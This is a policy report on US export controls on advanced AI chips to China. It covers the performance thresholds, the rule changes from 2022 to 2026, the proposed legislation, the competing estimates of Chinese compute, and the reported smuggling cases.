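# US chip export controls: their effect on competition between frontier AI developers, and their fit with free-market principles

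## What the controls are and whom they affect

US chip export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the machines and software needed to make them, to China and some other countries. The United States introduced them in October 2022 and has revised them many times since. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the 2022 restrictions as the biggest change in decades to US policy on technology exports to China.

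The controls may change the relative positions of the companies in the United States and China that build the most advanced AI models, and this report examines how. It also considers whether someone who favours free markets can consistently support the controls.

An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and handles licence applications under a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act. Officials review some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they expect to refuse, and others under "case-by-case review", which means they weigh each application on its facts. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and organisations to which nobody may sell controlled American technology without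 a licence.

### What an AI chip does

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of processor that Nvidia first sold for video games. An ordinary processor does a few things at a time, very fast, while a GPU has thousands of small cores that do simple arithmetic simultaneously. This suits AI because a modern model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and using it means doing many multiplications by those numbers at once.

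Training sets a model's parameters. The model makes predictions about a huge body of text and other data, and software repeatedly measures the errors and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them. Training a leading model on one chip would take centuries, so developers divide the work among many thousands of chips, which have to exchange their results constantly. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of GPUs needed to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single model could take millions by 2030. Nvidia's annual filing for fiscal 2026 describes systems in which hundreds of thousands of GPUs work together as one giant computer.

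Inference, which means running the finished model for users, takes little arithmetic per answer. The total is large, though, when a popular service answers millions of people at once or an AI agent generates text for hours while working on a programming task. The chip must also fetch parameters from memory for each new piece of text, so fast memory can matter as much as fast arithmetic. A developer also needs chips for experiments and has to divide a limited stock among all these uses. The computing capacity for all of them is usually called "compute".

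Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip that became the industry's standard. A chip with half the H100's peak arithmetic speed counts as 0.5 H100e. The unit leaves out memory, which sometimes matters. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as an H100 with fewer cores, tuned for inference and memory speed. The H20's H100e figure will therefore understate how useful it is for serving users.

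### The supply chain, and why Washington has a hold on it

Producing an AI chip involves several companies in several countries. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. Nvidia gets its silicon wafers from foundries, which are factories that make chips to other firms' designs, and names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. It buys memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, both Korean, and from Micron, which is American. The kind that matters most for AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and mounted right beside the processor. Joining memory and processor in one unit is a specialised step called advanced packaging. Contractors such as Hon Hai then do the final assembly.

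Chip factories rely on toolmakers. ASML, a Dutch company, sells scanners that print tiny patterns onto silicon wafers. Tokyo Electron of Japan and Applied Materials of California make other equipment. Chip designers depend on specialised software from a handful of suppliers, including the American firm Cadence.

Companies use American tools and software at many points in the chip supply chain, including in foreign-owned factories, and this is the basis for Washington's control over chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made in other countries if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese foundry that makes an advanced chip for a Chinese customer may therefore need an American licence, although neither company is in the United States. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to any firm that used American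 technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. It extended the rule to advanced computing chips in 2022, and to chipmaking equipment and HBM in 2024, which brought in Korean firms operating in China.

The United States has enforced its export controls on goods made abroad. In June 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, the German company Bosch agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million for sending Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million worth of sensors and car software without a licence. Bosch had made these products outside the United States and shipped them from there.

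This power has limits, however. American officials have preferred to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking tools, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the allies' controls still differ from the American ones. Congress is now considering a bill, the Match Act, that would press them harder. The version described in April by FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, would give allies 150 days to show progress before the Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule against their companies. China also has leverage over the supply chain, since it supplies gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets to manufacturers worldwide. In July 2025 BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms.

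### The parties

The companies at the centre of the dispute are frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the best performance yet reached. US developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The two groups start from very different positions in hardware. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a figure that includes chips made in China.

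Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Most of the top American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's service or a partner's. This matters for the controls because a company in Ohio or Jakarta can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own chips, which makes the developer's shortage of inference hardware less important. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites a source at a leading Chinese laboratory who told Nikkei Asia of worries that Washington will also limit Chinese open models.

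Customers headquartered in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that restrictions strengthen Chinese competitors. In an interview quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he called the policy a mistake that would be "hard to unwind". Nvidia wants to sell chips, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion could still be right. Huawei also makes AI chips and sells them to Chinese customers that Nvidia cannot fully serve.

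Cloud companies buy chips in bulk and rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese developers have rented chips from cloud companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google. Smaller cloud companies in Singapore and Malaysia have also rented chips to Chinese developers. Renting chips this way is called remote access, and most of it was unrestricted until November 2026.

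BIS is the agency in charge of the controls, but it doesn't always write the rules it issues. When it issued a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, it stated openly that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. President Trump has made some of the largest decisions himself, including the one in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip, to approved Chinese customers. He has also taken a close interest in Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied its members.

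That episode strengthened critics in both parties in Congress. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales and remote access, the Match Act would cover chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to track them.

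Beijing objects to the controls, but it wanted to replace foreign chips long before they were tightened in October 2022. That month it accused the United States of trying to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese businesses", AFP reported. A 2014 national plan had already aimed for a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes decades of official pressure on Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were generally better. Nvidia says in its filing that Beijing discourages customers from buying its data-centre products, even those designed to comply with American rules, so a Chinese developer that wants Nvidia chips may face resistance from both governments.

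### What the controls are for

The first official reasons for the controls were mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) argues that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, to make military planning and decisions faster and more accurate, and to monitor its own citizens. The case for restricting sales to the whole country, and not just to its army, is that the same chip can be used for a chatbot or in a weapons laboratory, and that Chinese policy encourages the armed forces to draw on commercial technology.

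The controls had a broader aim from the start. Three weeks before the rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told a technology conference that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead and must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). By the end of the Biden administration, officials were talking about AI itself in the same way. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the United States led the world in AI and that keeping that lead was critical.

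The Trump administration still speaks of American leadership, but it holds that this leadership depends partly on foreigners building on American products. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the chip to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The remote-access rule of November 2026 tightened the controls again in the name of national security, but BIS repeated in the same announcement that it wants the world to adopt American technology.

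Each of these purposes calls for a different test of success. If the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, the test is who ends up using them. If the aim is the largest possible lead in AI, the test is the gap between American and Chinese models. If the aim is to keep foreign customers on American hardware, a sale to China counts as a gain, whereas under the other two aims it is a loss or at least a risk.

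### Industrial policy and the three meanings of "free market"

The last of those aims resembles industrial policy, which is government action to strengthen chosen domestic industries or firms. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $52 billion for making and researching chips in the United States, is a clear example. Sullivan presented export controls and that spending as parts of one strategy. The controls themselves may not be industrial policy, though, since a government can restrict a sale purely to deny something to an adversary, even if a domestic company happens to benefit.

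People who cite the free market to oppose or defend the controls often mean different things by it. One meaning is free trade across borders, the principle that a willing seller in California should be able to deal with a willing buyer in Hangzhou. Every export control restricts such trade.

Another free-market principle is open competition at home, where companies win or lose customers on their merits, without the government influencing the result. Export controls can disturb this competition, but they don't always. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter seeking case-by-case review of a sale to China to certify that the sale will not delay any order from customers in the United States. This condition benefits American chip buyers and burdens American chip sellers.

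The phrase can also refer to limited government discretion, the idea that officials should act through general rules known in advance rather than strike bargains with individual firms. In August 2025 the government licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip on the understanding that it would receive 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia notes in its filing that the government never published a regulation to that effect.

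A single rule change can serve one free-market ideal and work against another. A flat ban on chips above a published level of performance stops trade in those chips but leaves officials very little to decide. When BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it made more trade possible but also gave officials more discretion over each sale.

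## How the rules decide which chips may be sold, and to whom

Whether an AI chip needs an export licence depends mainly on a score called total processing performance (TPP). BIS has at times added other criteria, such as memory speed. It also treats buyers differently according to where they are and who owns them.

### The performance score

TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Chips store numbers as strings of binary digits, or bits, and can do more calculations per second when the strings are shorter. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words. In symbols it is:

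TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles the rate of these operations because each counts as two, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually publish the doubled figure, so multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length usually gives the same result.

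Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the score is the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion, but this assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip, and BIS does not count that gain.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
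|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,919 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 8,000 |

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory, so the two chips have the same TPP. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster.

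BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The H20 is the same size and has a density of about 2.9. Without this measure, a buyer could link many small chips, each with a modest TPP, to do the work of a large one.

### How the limits moved from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, the second exactly. Nvidia responded by slowing the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the modified chip in China as the A800. It also slowed the links of the newer H100 to make the H800, which kept the full TPP of 15,832. Slower links hamper training, but Chinese buyers still got most of the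 arithmetic performance of Nvidia's best chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023 and replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a licence, as was a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 5.92. Chips below those limits could fall in what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a grey zone, where companies had to notify BIS before selling them. The zone started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

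Nvidia's H20 falls just outside the grey zone, because its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density is below 3.2. Neither test measured memory, so Nvidia could equip the chip with fast memory and still sell it without a licence.

The 2023 rule also restricted more buyers. Licence requirements now covered 43 countries, according to Mondaq, because BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from buying through intermediaries abroad. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China counted as Chinese wherever it took delivery.

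In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor. Chinese companies need this memory for AI chips of their own design, so the control limits what they can make as well as what they can buy. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, that month's rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

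The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. It would also have controlled exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. A customer could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The rule was never enforced, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not be.

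The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and the contractors that package and test chips to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip. They could overcome this presumption by showing, for example, that the bureau had approved the chip's designer or that the finished chip had too few transistors.

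The new administration then reversed itself on the H20 within months, without changing the published limits. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company in this way. In July officials told Nvidia that they would grant the licences, and the 15% arrangement followed in August. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP.

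### The January 2026 rule

BIS turned that decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews case by case any application to sell a chip to a buyer in China or Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is 81 points below the TPP limit, and the B200 exceeds both limits.

Several conditions make it hard for a company to design another chip only for China, like the H20. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter must explain any change in its specifications since launch. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers, so a chip designed only for China could not be shipped there at all. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before export. The exporter must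 also give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of any remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose owners are. The rule also gives American buyers priority, and separate terms give the government 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales.

This easier treatment covers only exports from the United States to China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

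Chinese buyers had a chance to comment on the conditions before BIS imposed them. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on their views to officials (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the changes.

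Lau and colleagues report that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped as of that month. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Until this rule, a Chinese company could often rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received a service, and no goods, software or technology crossed a border.

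The new rule controls hardware to restrict renting by companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to such companies.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' scores. An H100 scores 15,832, so a data centre passes the 12,000,000 limit with its 758th chip. It takes 334 B200s to pass the limit, or 223 of the newer B300s, which score 54,000 each according to National Law Review. These are small clusters by the standards of frontier developers. The roughly 25,000 A100s used for GPT-4 total about 125 million TPP, ten times the limit. Because the limit is this low, the rule can also catch large inference services.

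Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network. The limit also applies to chips already delivered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation if it later gives restricted customers access above the limit, even if it did not take part in importing the chips.

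Suppliers must ask a foreign data centre who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers data centres whose non-Chinese customers train or supply models for a Chinese company.

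Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift, so an operator that carries on without one cannot be sure what law it has broken. BIS will review applications case by case but, according to ChinaTalk, has not said what factors it will weigh.

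The rule has two large gaps. It does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. It also exempts computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products on a shopping site or videos in an app. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content and requires a report to BIS. But the same chips can run both kinds of system, and an outsider cannot easily tell which they are running. DayOne, which runs two big data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, which could plausibly claim the exemption for part of its use. If BIS accepts such claims without checking them, the exemption could undo much of the rule.

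Two further parts of the rule concern smuggling and custom-made chips:

- **Five more countries.** Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited users. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add more countries.
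- **Foundries.** BIS has removed some of the ways in which a foundry or packaging company could certify that a chip was not a restricted AI chip. If a designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized", the manufacturer may now need a licence to ship its advanced chips anywhere. Designers with headquarters outside Taiwan and certain allied countries cannot qualify as authorised, and Holland & Knight points out that this excludes Israeli firms as well as Chinese ones.

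The foundry change has had effects beyond AI. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but BIS has been slow to process licences in recent years.

BIS may also have lacked the power to do all this. It now maintains that a 2023 control already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed all along without anyone being told. WilmerHale adds that BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill but it has not become law, which would help a company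 challenge the rule in court.

### What Congress may add

As of 5 December 2026, none of the three bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 was law, and both chambers still had to pass the final text. Eastland points out that the defence act has passed every year for half a century, and that the White House usually lobbies for changes at this stage.

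The AI OVERWATCH Act is the most important bill for chip sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill, as introduced, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and would let Congress block a sale by joint resolution. Lawmakers have since rewritten it. Eastland describes a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Both also describe limits on remote access, which could settle part of the argument about BIS's authority.

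Under the Chip Security Act, exporters could track chips either by location or through an inventory. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has now announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia software that locates chips. Negotiators have softened the Match Act, the bill on chipmaking tools. It would now require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work.

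### Why fixed limits age, and what could replace them

A fixed limit falls further behind the best chips as they improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a limit set at the speed of today's best chip would be half the speed of the best chip in under a year and a half, and about an eleventh of it after five years.

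A fixed limit becomes stricter as chips improve, because Chinese buyers fall further behind American ones without any official deciding that they should. The limit also begins to cover ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285, above the 2023 limit of 4,800.

Chinese chips are also improving. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the H200's processing power at about 32% above that of Huawei's 910C. That implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the 910C, five times the H20's. Once a Chinese company can make a chip that good, refusing to sell H20s to China can still reduce the number of chips China has, but it doesn't keep China from getting chips with the H20's processing power.

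Officials can raise an outdated limit, but the change is abrupt. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent policy change shrank the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

One alternative is a rolling limit that stays a set distance behind the best American chip. The Trump administration has reportedly considered selling chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". With a doubling time of 1.43 years, those chips would be about half as fast as the best. The limit would never become obsolete, but it would let Chinese developers benefit from Nvidia's progress almost as quickly as their American rivals do.

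Phillips-Robins, who advised Commerce Secretary Raimondo on export controls, and Tan would tie the limit to Chinese chips instead. American companies could export chips as powerful as the best one that Chinese firms sell in commercially relevant quantities, so a prototype would not raise the limit. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei for customers, but Chinese developers would not automatically gain from faster progress in the United States. The H200 would currently be too powerful to qualify.

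A limit on each chip's performance doesn't limit how many chips are sold, and a developer can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The January rule addresses this with a cap of half of American shipments, but Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that it could still allow as many as 2 million H200s. They propose a cap based on each country's total compute. They estimate the American advantage at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggest a target of 8 or 9 to 1. If the true ratio is 10 to 1, a target of 8 to 1 would let China add a quarter to its present compute. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter version that would stop exports whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

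These proposals depend on a ratio that nobody knows accurately. To calculate it, officials would have to estimate Chinese production, smuggling, legal imports and how long chips last. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that any estimate will be wrong to some degree and suggest choosing the ratio according to which error would do more harm. Moolenaar's threshold lies inside Phillips-Robins and Tan's range for the current ratio, so his rule might allow or forbid sales depending on whose estimate officials used. Counting chips by location, Epoch AI gives the United States a 72% share and China 10%. At that ratio, about 7 to 1, all of these proposals would rule out further sales for now.

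## Where Chinese developers get their computing power

Chinese developers get computing power by buying foreign chips legally, buying smuggled ones, renting chips in data centres abroad, and using chips designed in China. No government publishes a total. Estimates by think tanks and newsletters, based on company accounts, indictments and press reports, range from just under 2 million to about 6 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

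### Legal purchases

Nvidia and AMD publish their sales, so analysts know more about legal purchases than about the other routes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates legal purchases at just over 460,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. Nvidia made the later chips it sold in China specially for that market, so those sales are easier to trace.

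| Chip | When Chinese companies could buy it | Chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to late 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to late 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | about the same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

A third of this compute came from the A800 and H800, which Nvidia could sell for only about a year before BIS changed its test. Nearly half came from the H20.

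The Commerce Department has since licensed many more chips. Reuters reports that it approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to data the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. That is close to the maximum of about 890,000 that IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated for the January rule, although Phillips-Robins and Tan thought the rule could allow 2 million. If all the approved chips were H200s, which count as one H100e each, they would add about 900,000 H100e, roughly double what Chinese companies had legally bought until then.

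Few if any of the approved chips seem to have reached China, though. None had shipped by May. The newsletter AI Central notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, and that Chinese customs officers had instructions to block the chip. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described successful shipments as "highly uncertain".

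Approvals are easily confused with sales. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying on 3 December that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China". If Warren meant the newly released figures, she was counting licences as sales.

Chinese companies also buy graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just under the limits, so they need no licence. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts this year's purchases for AI at more than a million cards. A card just below the TPP limit of 4,800 has about 30% of an H100's TPP, so each million cards adds at most about 300,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's list of legal purchases omits these cards. They are running short, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, so this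 supply may not last.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually work through companies in countries where buying the chips is legal. A company there orders servers, and intermediaries send some or all of them on to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade and corporate records to trace how restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

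Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the flow twice, once from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from evidence of chips on sale in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 about diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it on the assumption that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion. That rate is an educated guess, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100e.

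For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is not illegal in China, so reporters have been able to find dealers and ask about their business. The answers vary widely. Epoch AI's model allows for 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, the median estimate was about 700,000 H100e.

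ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period is 452,000 H100e, well inside Epoch AI's range. But the two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from a 2024 figure by another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch AI based its model of dealers on the same work. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried more Blackwells in 2025, and each Blackwell counts as more than two H100s.

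The Institute for Progress (IFP), also a Washington think tank, published a higher estimate in October 2026. IFP attributes about 22% of China's AI computing power this year to smuggling, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Mint. It puts the country's total at 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post coverage. These figures imply about 1 million smuggled H100e. Neither article gives a range or explains IFP's method.

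Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations, so the total depends heavily on how they turn out. In one, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. One of the three is a co-founder of the company. The indictment gives a figure only for servers that reached China in April and May 2025, worth $510 million, but it also alleges that most of the servers in the scheme went there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the servers sent to China were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

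Mint reports that an American export-control officer went to a warehouse in December 2025 to check on the servers and found dummies in their place. The visit later helped the prosecution, but the real servers were already gone. The United States had only eight such officers worldwide last year, including one in Southeast Asia. The total should reach 20 by the end of 2026.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed could buy the chips legally without a licence, so the question for investigators is where the other 50,000 or so went. Epoch AI counts them as possible smuggling, but its model allows that none may have reached China.

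Some Blackwell chips did reach China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that two Chinese firms listed Blackwell hardware in loan documents and gave its location as a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed and to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. One item was a rack of 72 chips, and Bloomberg's reporters could not establish how it had reached China. A few racks would account for very little of the shortfall. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US government added the company to a trade blacklist in November 2026.

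Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. Senators from both parties confronted him over this at the hearing on 3 December. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, cited "troubling reports" of diversion to Chinese-owned companies. Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Both senators relied largely on press reports, so their statements add no new evidence to the estimates of how many chips leaked.

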